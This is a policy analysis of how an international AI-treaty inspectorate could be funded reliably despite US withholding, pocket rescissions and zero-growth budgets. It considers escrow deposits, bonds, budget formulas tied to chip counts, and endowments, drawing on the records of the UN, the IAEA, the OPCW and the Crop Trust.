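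The president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then releases the money in instalments. The State Department decides which organizations to pay and "obligates" the money, meaning it makes a binding commitment to spend it. It can also withhold some of the money. In August 2026 The Jerusalem Post reported that the United States was holding back about $153.4 million from the UN as "policy-based withholdings", including $10.6 million meant for the Human Rights Council.

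### Forty years of conditions

In 1985 Congress passed an amendment by Senator Nancy Kassebaum and Representative Gerald Solomon that limited American payments to 20 percent of the UN budget, though the United States owed 25 percent. The limit would stay until the UN gave members votes on the budget in proportion to their dues. The UN never did, but in 1986 it agreed to seek consensus on budgets, which gave the largest payers much of what they wanted, and Congress relaxed the condition. American arrears still kept growing until the end of the decade.

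The Helms-Biden law of 1999 offered to pay $819 million of American arrears and to cancel another $107 million that the UN owed the United States. The money came in three parts, each with its own conditions, including the 22 percent ceiling and a 25 percent limit on peacekeeping dues. Senators Jesse Helms and Joe Biden had agreed on the outline in 1997, but a dispute over abortion and foreign aid held it up for two years. In December 2000 the UN accepted the ceiling but cut the American peacekeeping rate by less than Congress had demanded. Congress changed its condition and released the largest part, worth $582 million including the cancelled debt, only after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

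These laws did get the UN to change, so American legislators have some reason to think that withholding works. The abortion dispute is probably more worrying for an AI inspectorate, because an argument unrelated to AI could hold up its dues.

Under the two laws on Palestinian membership, from 1990 and 1994, the only change an organization can make to get its money is to reverse the admission. The waiver that let the United States rejoin UNESCO was narrow. The Congressional Research Service says the administration had to report that paying would counter Chinese influence or serve other national interests. The waiver was due to expire in September 2025, and would have ended sooner if the Palestinians had gained full membership of the UN or another UN agency without an agreement negotiated with Israel.

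An AI treaty open to every state could trigger the same laws once Palestine joined. The drafters might avoid this by keeping the inspectorate outside the UN system, because the laws cover the UN and bodies belonging to or affiliated with it. The United States kept paying the OPCW, an independent organization, after Palestine joined in 2018. Congress could also exempt the inspectorate by name in the law that puts the treaty into effect.

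### The 2025 rescissions

Congress can also take back money it has already approved. In July 2025 it passed the *Rescissions Act of 2025*, which cancelled $33 million of the dues account's 2024 money and $168.8 million of its 2025 money. The act followed the ordinary procedure, in which the president asks for a cancellation and both houses agree.

A month later President Trump cancelled a larger sum without their agreement. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which Congress passed after President Nixon refused to spend money on programs he disliked, lets a president propose a cancellation and freeze the money for 45 days while Congress considers it. If Congress doesn't pass a bill approving the cancellation, the president has to release the money. In a "pocket rescission", the president sends the proposal so late that the fiscal year ends during the 45 days and the frozen money expires.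 The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) points out that inaction by Congress then ends spending it would normally preserve.

Trump sent his proposal on 28 August 2025. The White House's *Proposed Rescissions of Budgetary Resources* (2025) lists $520.5 million from the dues account and $392.5 million from the peacekeeping account, and describes the dues cut as eliminating funding for the UN regular budget and for organizations such as UNESCO. The next day, OMB (2025) sent a letter moving the money to a line labelled "withheld pending rescission". Together with the July law, this took away $689 million, or 45 percent, of the dues Congress had approved for the year.

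The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, considers the maneuver illegal. Its opinion *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2025) put the end of the 45 days at 23 October, more than three weeks after the money expired. The opinion repeated GAO's view that a president may not withhold money past its expiry date, but it did not release any money.

### What the courts have decided

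Aid groups sued over frozen foreign aid in February 2025. In August an appeals court ruled that they had no valid legal basis for their claims, but it did not decide whether the freeze was constitutional, according to PBS's *Appeals court lets Trump administration suspend or end billions in foreign aid*. The trial judge, Amir Ali, then relied on a different law to order the government to commit about $10.5 billion before the money expired on 30 September.

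Four days before that deadline, the Supreme Court suspended the order for the $4 billion of aid that Trump had proposed to cancel, in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025). The majority's preliminary view was that the 1974 Act probably prevents recipients from suing to enforce an appropriation, and that the harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs outweighed the harm to the aid groups. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out in dissent that the money would expire within days, so a temporary order would keep it from the recipients "for all time". The Act lets the head of GAO sue, and the executive branch had argued a month earlier that recipients could sue too.

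Roll Call's *Supreme Court allows US to cancel $4 billion in foreign aid funds* (2025) notes that this case did not cover money for the UN and other international organizations. The ruling therefore did not settle whether a president may cancel treaty dues in this way. An inspectorate would probably have an even weaker position than the aid groups, because it would be an international body asking an American court to make the president pay it, and the foreign affairs argument would apply fully.

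Trump used the device again on 25 September 2026, for $810 million across 11 accounts. More than two thirds of it was for services to refugees and other migrants. GAO objected again, and several states and groups of grant recipients sued. Hood-Nuño (2026) reports in *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds* that Judge Jia Cobb suspended the expiry date for nearly $56 million in housing grants, because the groups might otherwise lose the money permanently. A court can therefore keep funds from expiring, at least for domestic grants.

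Congress has not banned pocket rescissions. Two Democratic senators tried to cancel the 2026 rescission and to prohibit rescission proposals within 90 days of the funds' expiry, but the Republican chair of the Senate Budget Committee blocked them, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). Some Republicans also want limits, and the question was likely to come up again when temporary government funding ran out on 11 December 2026. At the start of October, the legality of pocket rescissions was still unsettled.

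An appropriation for an AI inspectorate could avoid the problem by having no expiry date. A president could still freeze the money for 45 days, but it would not expire during the freeze. The State Department could also obligate the money early, since both the July law and the OMB letter applied only to unobligated money.

### How China budgets and pays

Much less is public about China. Its fiscal year is the calendar year. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, approves the central budget each March and has never rejected one. The budget has separate lines for dues to international organizations and for peacekeeping.

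This calendar might explain why China doesn't pay the UN in January, although Chinese law allows some spending before the March vote. It can't explain why the last instalment for 2025 arrived at the end of October, and outsiders can't see who chooses the payment date.

A Chinese promise to pay for several years would face fewer legal obstacles than an American one, because the leadership doesn't risk losing a budget vote. For the same reason, writing the promise into Chinese law would add little, since the leadership could change the law. In 2015 Xi Jinping announced a ten-year, $1 billion peace and development fund with the UN. China then pledged $200 million over ten years to the resulting UN trust fund. It may have meant to spend the rest through other channels, but a body that had budgeted for the full $1 billion would have faced a large shortfall.

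### What it takes to undo each commitment

The table ranks six ways for the United States to commit future dues, from weakest to strongest.

| Commitment | What stops the money |
|---|---|
| Treaty pledge | Congress does nothing |
| Multi-year authorization | Congress does nothing |
| Advance appropriation | A new law, or a pocket rescission if the money expires |
| Permanent appropriation | A new law, or open defiance of the existing one |
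| Promissory notes | Refusal to honor a debt |
| Cash in escrow | Seizing or freezing the account |

A multi-year authorization permits Congress to appropriate money later. It provides no more cash than a treaty pledge, although it sounds more secure. It is mainly useful for settling arguments about conditions in advance.

In an advance appropriation, Congress approves money that the government can spend only in a later fiscal year. Congress funds medical care for veterans this way so that hospitals don't suffer when the next budget is late. For an inspectorate, this would remove the danger that Congress fails to act. Opponents would have to pass a law to cancel the money or find a president willing to let it expire.

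A permanent appropriation, like the one for interest on the national debt, pays out every year without another vote. Congress has done something close to this for foreign governments. In 2024 it provided about $7 billion for 20 years of payments and services to Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Palau, whose agreements with the United States give the American military access to a large part of the Pacific. This is the best evidence that Congress would make a long commitment abroad, but it was paying for military access, and an AI treaty's supporters would have to persuade it that inspections of Chinese data centers were worth as much.

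In such a law, "The Treasury shall pay" is safer wording than "funds are available for", because the 1974 Act does not override laws that require the government to spend money. Kagan describes how courts in the 1970s often ruled against Nixon after asking whether the law ordered the spending or left him a choice.

A promissory note is a written promise to pay a fixed sum on demand. Governments often give such notes to the World Bank, which cashes them as it needs the money. The United States normally issues notes only after Congress has appropriated the funds, so Congress still has to vote. If the United States or China refused to honor a note, no court could easily force it to pay. But refusing would look much more like defaulting on a debt than cutting a contribution, and the country's finance ministry would probably resist it.

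The first four rows hardly differ for China, because the same leadership controls all of them. Washington would learn something new about Beijing's intentions only from notes and, above all, cash.

### Five years' American dues in escrow

Escrow means a neutral third party holds the money and releases it on agreed terms. Each government could deposit five years' dues when it ratified the treaty, which is presumably when it wants the treaty most. Neither deposit would become final until both had arrived.

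Five years of American dues at $88 million a year come to $440 million. The deposit could be smaller, because the money waiting in the account would earn interest. If the account pays out every January and earns interest at a rate r, the deposit needed for T years of dues D is

deposit = D × [1 + 1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r)² + … + 1/(1 + r)ᵀ⁻¹]

At 5 percent interest the American deposit would be $400 million, which happens to equal the inspectorate's budget for a year.

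| January of year | In the account | Paid to the inspectorate | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400.0 million | $88 million | $312.0 million |
| 2 | $327.6 million | $88 million | $239.6 million |
| 3 | $251.6 million | $88 million | $163.6 million |
| 4 | $171.8 million | $88 million | $83.8 million |
| 5 | $88.0 million | $88 million | $0 |

At 3 percent interest, the deposit would have to be $415 million. At 5 percent, China would have to deposit about $364 million for dues of $80 million a year.

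Even if only the United States paid in advance, the inspectorate would be much safer. China's usual late payment would then leave a gap of less than two weeks, which a small reserve could cover.

The deposit has weaknesses too. If the budget grew by 3 percent a year, American dues over the five years would total $467 million, and Congress would have to appropriate the other $27 million in the usual way. In the sixth year the inspectorate would be as exposed to an American refusal to pay as it would be without the escrow. A rolling deposit would be better. Each January the United States would pay in the dues for a year further ahead, so that the account always held five years' worth. If the United States stopped paying, the inspectorate would still have four years' dues to draw on while it looked for other money.

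Getting the first deposit through Congress would be hard because it would equal about a quarter of the 2025 dues account and count against a single year's budget. Legislators would also ask what happens if China leaves the treaty. The United States could reasonably get its unused money back in that case, provided the test is a formal withdrawal and not the president's opinion of Chinese behavior. If the United States itself left, the escrow agent could return the unused money in the years when the dues would have been owed, so that leaving would not bring an immediate windfall.

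The two governments would also have to agree on where to keep the money. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves in 2022, and China would hardly leave a large deposit where the United States could freeze it. As with the reserve, splitting the money between countries and currencies would help.

### Selling bonds against future dues

The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) offers another way to spend long-term pledges before governments pay them. Since 2006, Britain, France, Italy and other governments have signed legally binding agreements to pay it fixed sums over periods of up to about 20 years. IFFIm sells bonds and gives the proceeds to Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries. It repays the bondholders as the governments' payments arrive. It borrows much less than the pledges are worth, so one late payment shouldn't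 cause a default.

The United States and China are not among its donors. The United States has supported Gavi with ordinary annual aid instead. In 2024 the Biden administration pledged at least $1.58 billion over five years. A year later Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the next administration's health secretary, announced that the United States would stop contributing.

Investors would probably buy bonds backed by an American pledge to an AI inspectorate, but the price would depend on what stood behind the pledge. If it had the same legal status as Treasury debt, they would buy it almost as readily. If each payment still needed an appropriation, they would look at the record on UN dues. Suppose they normally want a return of r, and think there is a chance q each year that payments stop for good. They would then need a promised return of

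(1 + r) / (1 − q) − 1

If r is 5 percent and q is 10 percent, the rate is 16.7 percent. Five yearly payments of $88 million, starting in a year, would raise $381 million if investors saw no risk, but only $284 million at this rate. The 10 percent figure for q is a guess, and after 2025 it may be too low.

American states and cities sell bonds whose repayment depends on yearly appropriations, usually at interest rates only slightly above those on their ordinary debt. Investors trust these bonds because a state or city that stopped paying would find it expensive to borrow again. The same pressure on the federal government would be weak unless investors saw an unpaid pledge to the inspectorate as a sign that Treasury bonds were at risk, and they didn't react that way when the United States left its UN dues unpaid.

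A Chinese pledge might sell better. China pays the UN late but in full, and it already sells dollar bonds to foreign investors. Investors would want a contract that fixed the payment dates and could be enforced in a foreign court. They would also worry about American sanctions, which could block the payments even if China wanted to make them.

Even cheap bonds would suit an inspectorate less well than they suit a vaccine program. Vaccinating a child five years sooner can save a life, but an inspectorate can't carry out next decade's inspections now. If it spent the bond money on salaries, its later dues would go to repaying bondholders. It could sensibly use bonds to build a reserve or buy verification equipment. For running costs, a Congress willing to make a binding pledge should pay cash into escrow instead, because the Treasury can borrow more cheaply than an inspectorate.

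### Can a legislature bind its successors?

A later Congress can repeal a permanent appropriation as easily as any other statute, and many lawyers and legislators would object to any attempt to bind it. But governments make commitments that outlast a legislature whenever they borrow or sign a contract, and breaking them can be costly. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised to savings banks. An inspectorate could not count on a similar remedy, because a treaty with other governments is not a commercial contract.

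Escrow largely avoids the legal question. A Congress that pays $400 million into escrow has spent its own money, as it does when it buys a warship that will serve for decades. Later Congresses can refuse to add more or vote to leave the treaty, but they can't recover the money on demand.

The democratic objection is harder to answer. The Constitution limits army appropriations to two years because the framers did not want a powerful force to operate without regular approval from elected representatives. Some voters might feel the same about foreign inspectors in American data centers. That suspicion would be more justified for a permanent appropriation than for a deposit with a fixed end date. The deposit could also match the treaty's notice period, so a country that had to give two years' notice before leaving would pay two years' dues in advance. For the United States, that would be about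 $172 million at 5 percent interest. It would commit future Congresses to pay for little more than the inspections the treaty already required them to accept.

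## Zero-growth budgets

A government that wants fewer inspections can refuse to agree to a larger budget and then pay its share of the smaller one in full and on time. It owes nothing, so it keeps its vote. Holding five years' dues in escrow wouldn't prevent this, because it would secure only the American share of whatever budget the members had agreed. A reserve would be little help either, because no late payment would arrive to refill it.

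Governments usually freeze an agency's budget in one of two ways. Zero real growth lets the budget rise only with inflation. Zero nominal growth keeps the amount of money the same, so it buys less each year. For 2026 and 2027 the IAEA's secretariat proposed zero real growth, but members agreed on zero nominal growth, which left the yearly budget at €442.1 million. The IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts the difference at 3.8 percent a year, or €51 million in total. The gap is about €17 million in the first year and €34 million in the second, because each missed increase also lowers every later budget.

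### What a freeze costs

At 3 percent inflation, a frozen budget loses about 26 percent of its purchasing power in ten years. The model inspectorate would still receive $400 million, but that would buy only what $298 million buys today. The freeze would take more than eight years to reduce purchasing power by 22 percent, the share of the budget that an American refusal to pay would remove at once.

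Growth in the work does the same damage much faster. If the work grows by a fraction g each year and the budget only tracks inflation, then after n years

share of the work covered = 1 / (1 + g)ⁿ

The table uses growth of 30 percent a year.

| After | Cost of the work, in today's money | Covered if the budget tracks inflation | Covered if the budget is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $520 million | 77 percent | 75 percent |
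| 3 years | $879 million | 46 percent | 42 percent |
| 5 years | $1,485 million | 27 percent | 23 percent |

One year of zero real growth would therefore leave a slightly larger funding gap than an American refusal to pay, and no member would be in breach of the treaty.

Nobody knows how fast an inspectorate's work would grow. Baker's sampling formula suggests it would grow with the number of chips. If the number of chips in the world doubles and a serious violation still requires the same number, inspectors have to examine about twice as many to have the same chance of detecting it. More powerful chips would add to the work, because a violation would require fewer of them. Cameras and automated checks would reduce the work, perhaps by a lot.

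### The Geneva Group and consensus

In The Korea Times, Tilemann and Carlson trace zero-growth budgets to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of the largest Western contributors. They say the group began consulting in the 1960s to restrain spending as international organizations took in many new members. In the 1980s it started to impose zero real growth across the UN system, whatever each organization did, and it later moved to zero nominal growth.

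Consensus budgeting made zero growth easier to enforce. In December 1986, while the Kassebaum-Solomon amendment was holding down American payments, the General Assembly agreed that a smaller committee would consider the budget's total in advance and make its recommendations by consensus. The largest payers could then object to the total before anyone had divided it up. The Charter still allows the Assembly to adopt a budget by vote, and it has occasionally done so. In December 2007 it adopted a two-year budget by 142 votes to one, with the United States casting the only vote against.

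Any member can hold up a consensus, but an objection from the United States carries more weight than one from a country that pays 0.001 percent of the budget, because the other members know how much funding would be lost if the United States stopped paying.

Governments that want a bigger budget also give in to the pressure. In May 2026 the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) described the IAEA's consecutive zero nominal growth budgets as cuts in real terms that would not be sustainable. The EU then supported another one "in the spirit of consensus". At the same meeting it backed a proposal to raise the IAEA's working capital fund to a twelfth of the regular budget, which would help with late dues but would not end the freeze.

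Secretariats also limit their budget requests before negotiations start. Grossi proposed budgets with zero real growth for 2022–2023 and again for 2024–2025. In *Reforming the UN Won’t Get the US to Pay* (The Global Observatory, 2026), Eugene Chen describes the UN Secretariat's "long practice of self-censoring its budget requests". When a secretariat does this, members never see an estimate of what the work would cost. An AI inspectorate could publish that estimate every year, separately from its proposed budget.

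### Two inspectorates under zero growth

The IAEA's verification budget rose 25 percent before inflation, from €131 million in 2014 to €163.8 million in 2023, according to Mayhew and Kirsten (2023) in *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*. The whole budget rose 22 percent, so members gave inspections a little protection. Budget increases didn't always match inflation. In 2023 the agency needed 11.6 percent more to keep up with prices, but members approved 6.6 percent, a real cut of about 4.5 percent.

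The agency's work grew in the meantime, though it is hard to say by how much. In 2004 it had safeguards agreements with 152 states and carried out 2,302 inspections (IAEA, *Annual Report 2004*, 2005). By 2022 it was drawing conclusions about 188 countries, but many of the newer agreements cover countries with almost no nuclear material. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 "in-field verification activities" (IAEA, 2025), a broader category than inspections. The IAEA has never had to absorb growth anywhere near 30 percent a year.

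Donors have filled some of the gap. For 2026 the agency listed €159.4 million of operations that would need voluntary money because its regular budget could not cover them. But it does not use voluntary money for inspectors' salaries, as WTTL's *GAO Report Highlights Funding Pressures at IAEA* notes. Donors can therefore pay for equipment and training, but the number of inspectors still depends on the frozen regular budget.

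Equipment has sometimes fallen behind too. In an undated IAEA statement against zero growth, the agency's head told members that its laboratory lacked the equipment for particle analysis, its most sensitive test, and asked how he could offer credible conclusions without it. He was asking for money, so he had reason to put it strongly. It is much harder to point to a violation that the IAEA missed because of its budget.

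The OPCW's freeze was tighter but easier to justify. Its budget rose from about €75 million a year in the late 2000s to €83 million in 2026, an increase of about a tenth, while Dutch prices rose by roughly half. Its inspections of chemical plants increased from around 200 a year to around 240 before the pandemic. But in the earlier period its inspectors spent most of their time watching countries destroy their chemical weapons, and that work largely ended as the declared stockpiles ran out. An AI inspectorate has no similar prospect of a shrinking workload.

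### The increase of 2003

Members have made one large exception to zero growth, for inspections. In July 2003 the IAEA's board agreed to raise the verification budget from $89.3 million to $108.7 million by 2007, an increase of 21.7 percent after inflation. In the IAEA's *Statement to the Board of Governors*, Mohamed ElBaradei, then the director general, called this the first budget based on real needs after a decade and a half under a preset ceiling.

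The secretariat had asked for $108.5 million for 2004, but the increase was gradual and funding would not reach that level until 2007, according to figures in the IAEA's *Report to the Board of Governors by the Co-Chairmen* (2003).

The 2003 deal also required concessions. GAO had found in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998) that two groups were limiting the money for stronger safeguards. The major contributors held the total to zero real growth, and developing countries insisted on a balance between inspections and technical aid. The deal therefore gave the agency's other programs $5.7 million on top of the $19.4 million for verification, and linked future targets for technical aid to changes in the regular budget. Members in arrears got ten years to pay off their debts, up from five, and poorer countries kept their discounts on inspection costs for another two to four years.

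The board was dealing with nuclear crises in Iraq, Iran and North Korea at the time, and might not have agreed to the deal without them. An AI inspectorate that waited for a similar moment could fall years behind. It could at least avoid some of the bargaining by budgeting for inspections separately from any program to share the benefits of AI.

### Washington's conditions in 2026

A government can also withhold agreed dues to get a smaller budget. The General Assembly approved $3.45 billion for 2026, about $200 million more than Guterres had proposed and 7 percent less than the year before, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026) puts the cut at 15 percent, perhaps calculated from the lower proposal, and projects that the UN will abolish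 about 2,900 posts.

Four months later the United States asked for more. Reuters' *US conditions for paying UN dues include China curbs, report says* summarizes two diplomatic notes obtained by Devex, a development news service. In them, Washington called for nine "quick-hit" reforms before it released more money, including a new pension system, fewer senior posts, an end to long-distance business-class travel for many staff and a 10 percent cut to long-standing peacekeeping missions that it considered ineffective. It also wanted to stop China from paying tens of millions of dollars a year into a fund in Guterres's office, although this would not save other members any money. Guterres replied that assessed contributions were "non-negotiable" and that reform was a separate matter, according to Reuters' *UN’s Guterres says money owed by US is ‘non-negotiable’* (2026).

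Chen argued in May that budget cuts would not get the Trump administration to pay what it owed, and noted that the White House had requested no money for the UN's 2027 regular budget. The September payments don't settle whether he was right, because he had allowed that the United States might pay enough to keep its vote.

If cutting the budget doesn't persuade the debtor to resume paying, it leaves the inspectorate worse off. Suppose the United States pays the model inspectorate nothing and the other members cut the budget by 7 percent to satisfy it. Together, those members then owe $290 million instead of $312 million. The inspectorate loses $22 million from governments that were paying and still receives nothing from the United States.

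### The case for restraint

The large contributors have a fair complaint about who decides the budget. If the model inspectorate doubled its budget, a country at the bottom of the scale would pay $4,000 more a year and the United States $88 million more. Schaefer told GZERO Media that members with little "financial skin in the game" often vote on UN budgets.

There is also evidence of waste, or at least poor control. The UN has nearly 4,000 mandates and, as part of its reform program, is considering merging agencies whose work overlaps. The USAID Office of Inspector General (2026) found that an unclear definition of a "credible" allegation and long internal reviews hindered the UN's reporting of misconduct to American investigators. Chen opposes arbitrary cuts but thinks reform of staff pay and donor-controlled trust funds is overdue.

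Most of this concerns the wider UN, but the IAEA was also at fault. In 1998 GAO reported that the agency had no long-term plan showing what its stronger safeguards would cost or how to judge their effectiveness, so contributors could reasonably refuse to pay more. Pressure has also produced savings. The IAEA says it identified €10.7 million in lasting efficiencies for 2022–2023, but for 2026–2027 it found only €4.4 million, less than a tenth of what it lost to the freeze.

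None of this justifies giving every organization the same budget limit. Capping administrative spending while letting inspection spending grow would address most of the complaints about waste.

### Tying the budget to the number of chips

A treaty could set a formula that raises the inspection budget with the number of monitored chips. The formula would have to be binding. When the IAEA's secretariat drafted the 2026–2027 budget, it reviewed measures of rising demand, but members still froze the budget.

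Suppose half of the model inspectorate's costs grow in proportion to the number of chips, while the other half, including headquarters, rise only with inflation. With 30 percent more chips each year, the budget would reach $943 million in today's money after five years, and American dues would rise from $88 million to $207 million. Few legislatures would agree to that without a limit. Capping real growth at 15 percent a year would hold the budget to about $805 million and American dues to $177 million.

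The formula would give governments only a small reason to hide chips. If the United States hid 1 percent of the world's monitored chips, the budget would fall by $2 million and American dues by $440,000. A bigger problem is that a chip is a poor unit of work, since one new processor can replace several old ones. Members would need to revise the formula every few years, and the old one would stay in force until they agreed on a replacement.

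If Congress refused to fund the higher dues, the United States would at least be in arrears, and penalties and reserves would matter again.

### Budgets without unanimous agreement

When members can't agree on a budget, the simplest fallback is to renew the last one automatically. The draft by Scher and colleagues doesn't provide for this. The European Union has a similar rule, which lets it spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month until it adopts a new one.

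Automatically renewing the previous budget when governments can't agree on a new one would keep the inspectors paid, but any government that wanted zero nominal growth could get it by blocking agreement. The treaty should therefore adjust the renewed budget for inflation and workload, so that a government seeking a cut has to persuade the others.

IAEA members, like UN members, can pass a budget by a two-thirds vote. They rarely do so over a large contributor's objections because that contributor can refuse to pay. Suppose a majority raises the model inspectorate's budget from $400 million to $520 million over American and Chinese objections. If the two countries keep paying their old dues, income still rises to about $470 million. If they pay nothing, it falls to $302 million. The vote raises income only if they pay at least 59 percent of their old dues.

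A double-majority rule would lower the risk of a walkout. It could require a budget's supporters to make up two thirds of the members and pay two thirds of the dues. At 22 and 20 percent of the dues, the United States and China could block a budget together but not alone. If each member's share were capped at 10 percent, the two would need allies paying roughly another 13 percent, possibly including Japan and Germany.

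## Endowments

The model inspectorate would depend less on yearly decisions in Washington and Beijing if it had an income of its own. An endowment is capital that an organization invests and tries never to spend. The organization spends part of the return each year and reinvests the rest so that the capital keeps up with inflation. A reserve of $100 million would replace American dues for a little over a year. The same sum in an endowment would provide only about $4 million a year, but would do so indefinitely.

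### How much capital it would take

The draw rate is the percentage of an endowment that its owner spends each year. To last, an endowment has to earn at least that much after fees and inflation. Many funds draw about 4 percent because a mixture of shares and bonds has returned roughly that much over long periods. The Crop Trust, an international organization that supports seed collections, caps its draw at 4 percent and aims for a real return of at least 4 percent over ten-year periods, according to its *2025 Financial Statements*. If the real return were only 3 percent and the draw were 4 percent, the fund would lose more than a fifth of its purchasing power in 25 years.

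The capital needed is

endowment = yearly income ÷ draw rate

so at 4 percent the members have to put up 25 years' income at the start.

| Dues replaced | Yearly income | Capital at 3 percent | Capital at 4 percent | Capital at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $88 million | $2.9 billion | $2.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| United States and China | $168 million | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $3.4 billion |
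| All members | $400 million | $13.3 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion |

These sums are enormous for a treaty body and fairly small for the AI industry. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years. At that rate they would spend $10 billion in a month and $2.2 billion in about a week.

The table assumes that the inspectorate's costs rise only with inflation. If they rise faster, the draw has to start lower so that the fund can grow too:

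endowment = first year's income ÷ (real return − real growth in costs)

Replacing all dues would take an endowment of $20 billion if it earned a real return of 4 percent and costs grew by 2 percent a year. If costs grew by 4 percent or more, no endowment could cover them indefinitely. An inspectorate whose work grew with the number of chips would therefore still need dues, and an endowment could pay for at most a fixed core of its work.

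### Two endowments and a proposal

The United Nations University (UNU), a network of 13 research institutes based in Tokyo, gets nothing from the UN's regular budget. Japan pledged $100 million in capital when the university was founded in the 1970s, and other host governments later endowed individual institutes. The university's *UNU Work Programme and Budget Estimates for the Biennium 2026-2027* (2025) projects that the endowment will provide $35.9 million over two years, or 30 percent of the budget. The university limits its draw to 5 percent of the fund's average value over five years, a limit it copied in 1999 from American universities with similar endowments. It now draws 4.5 percent, which implies a fund of about $400 million.

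The Crop Trust's endowment is about the same size, worth $398 million at the end of 2025 according to the Crop Trust's *Finance and Investment*. Donors had contributed $296.8 million by June 2026, including $83.2 million from Germany and $81.5 million from the United States (Crop Trust 2026). After two decades of fundraising, the endowment was still less than half the $850 million the organization was trying to reach in the mid-2010s.

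Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), suggested a $50 billion endowment that would yield 3 to 5 percent a year, according to Devex's *WHO chief eyes idea of a $50B endowment fund*. No government appears to have pledged the capital. In May 2025, WHO's members approved a 20 percent rise in dues and a two-year budget of $4.2 billion (WHO 2025). That budget was 21 percent below the original plan, a cut that Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap* links to the planned American withdrawal.

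| | Capital | Yearly income | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations University | About $400 million (estimate) | $18 million | 30 percent |
| Crop Trust | $398 million | $10 million | 47 percent |
| WHO proposal | $50 billion | $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion | 71 to 119 percent |

In 2025, new contributions to the Crop Trust's endowment fell from a record $37.7 million to $57,000. That drop would have put an organization that depended on yearly gifts in serious trouble. The Crop Trust spent $10 million from its endowment, slightly more than in 2024, and the fund still grew because investments returned 14.3 percent. The same drop in a year of poor returns would have been harder to absorb.

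The United Nations University reports no direct effect from the UN's cash crisis, and says its institutes without large endowments are more vulnerable when donors change their priorities. The university's governing council is wary of opening new institutes unless the host government provides substantial capital.

### Why few intergovernmental bodies have one

Treaty bodies can manage investments. According to UNJSPF's *United Nations Joint Staff Pension Fund Financial Statements for 2025* (2026), the fund that pays UN staff pensions held $107.5 billion at the end of 2025, more than ten times the endowment the model inspectorate would need to replace all its dues. But that money comes from staff and their employers and in effect belongs to the pensioners, so the fund's size doesn't show that governments could be persuaded to hand over capital for an endowment.

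One obstacle is that legislators would see the whole contribution in a single year's budget. An American contribution of $2.2 billion would be larger than the entire account from which the United States paid its international dues in 2025. The long-term cost would be much smaller. If the Treasury borrowed the money at 4.5 percent, it would pay $99 million a year in interest and save $88 million a year in dues. After a few years of inflation, the savings would exceed the interest.

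Governments would also lose leverage. Congress has won changes at the UN by attaching conditions to its payments, which it could not do with money it had already given. Even governments that like an organization seem to prefer shorter commitments. UNU's early hosts gave generous capital grants, but later ones would promise only operating support for a fixed period.

In 2017 Germany's state development bank lent the Crop Trust €50 million on easy terms, and the Crop Trust invested the money and kept the gains. By June 2026 this had added about $5.5 million to its endowment. Such a loan costs the lender little, but it builds capital slowly, and a fall in the markets could leave the borrower owing more than it has.

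### The donors' terms

If a government could take back the capital it gave, it could threaten the inspectorate with the loss of 25 years' income instead of one year's dues. The Crop Trust's founders avoided this by making contributions to its endowment non-reimbursable. An AI treaty should do the same, and should count pledged capital only once it has been paid.

Members might respond to the endowment by cutting their dues. Suppose the model inspectorate has a $2.2 billion endowment that pays $88 million a year, and members cut total dues by the same amount, from $400 million to $312 million. The budget stays at $400 million, but the United States and China now owe $131 million of it between them, or 33 percent instead of 42 percent. The inspectorate is therefore safer if they stop paying, but part of the endowment's income replaces dues from reliable members.

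An endowment would do more with the same capital if the treaty credited the income from each donor's contribution against that donor's own dues. The United States would give $2.2 billion, and its annual dues would be $88 million. It would owe nothing in a year when its share of the endowment earned that much, and $18 million in a year when its share earned only $70 million. This would protect the inspectorate against nearly all American withholding. It would also give Congress something in return, since American taxpayers would no longer have to pay the full dues every year.

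### Gifts from laboratories and their founders

AI companies and their founders could supply the capital more easily than most governments. Some technology money already reaches international organizations. United Nations University's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists $399,698 from Schmidt Sciences, co-founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and $220,080 from Microsoft Japan. Together they gave less than 2 percent of what the university received that year. Google has given the Crop Trust $2 million for projects but nothing for its endowment.

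These organizations do research or look after seeds, so they are poor precedents for a body that would inspect its donors. The Crop Trust is a slightly better one, because seed and pesticide companies have a commercial interest in the collections it supports. These companies and their trade associations have given about $3.5 million to the endowment, just over 1 percent of the total, which is too little for a company to expect much influence.

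A gift of capital is safer than a yearly donation in one respect, because the donor can't withdraw it after an unwelcome inspection. The inspectorate's managers might still go easy on the donor in the hope of a second gift. Other governments might suspect that an American company had bought gentler treatment, and China would have an incentive to say so even if it wasn't true.

The most dangerous gift would be shares, which make up most of founders' wealth. If a quarter of the $10 billion endowment were shares in one laboratory, and inspectors found a violation that halved the company's value, the fund would lose $1.25 billion. The inspectorate's own finding would eventually cut its budget by $50 million a year, or an eighth.

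Refusing such gifts would not remove the problem. A handful of companies that invest heavily in AI make up around a third of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. An ordinary diversified endowment would therefore have much of its money in the industry it was helping to restrain, and an order to halt large training runs could sharply reduce the endowment's value. The inspectorate would also know about violations before investors did. It would need outside managers who never speak to its inspectors, and a rule against owning shares in AI developers, cloud providers or chip makers. In recent years, that rule would have meant missing some very good returns.

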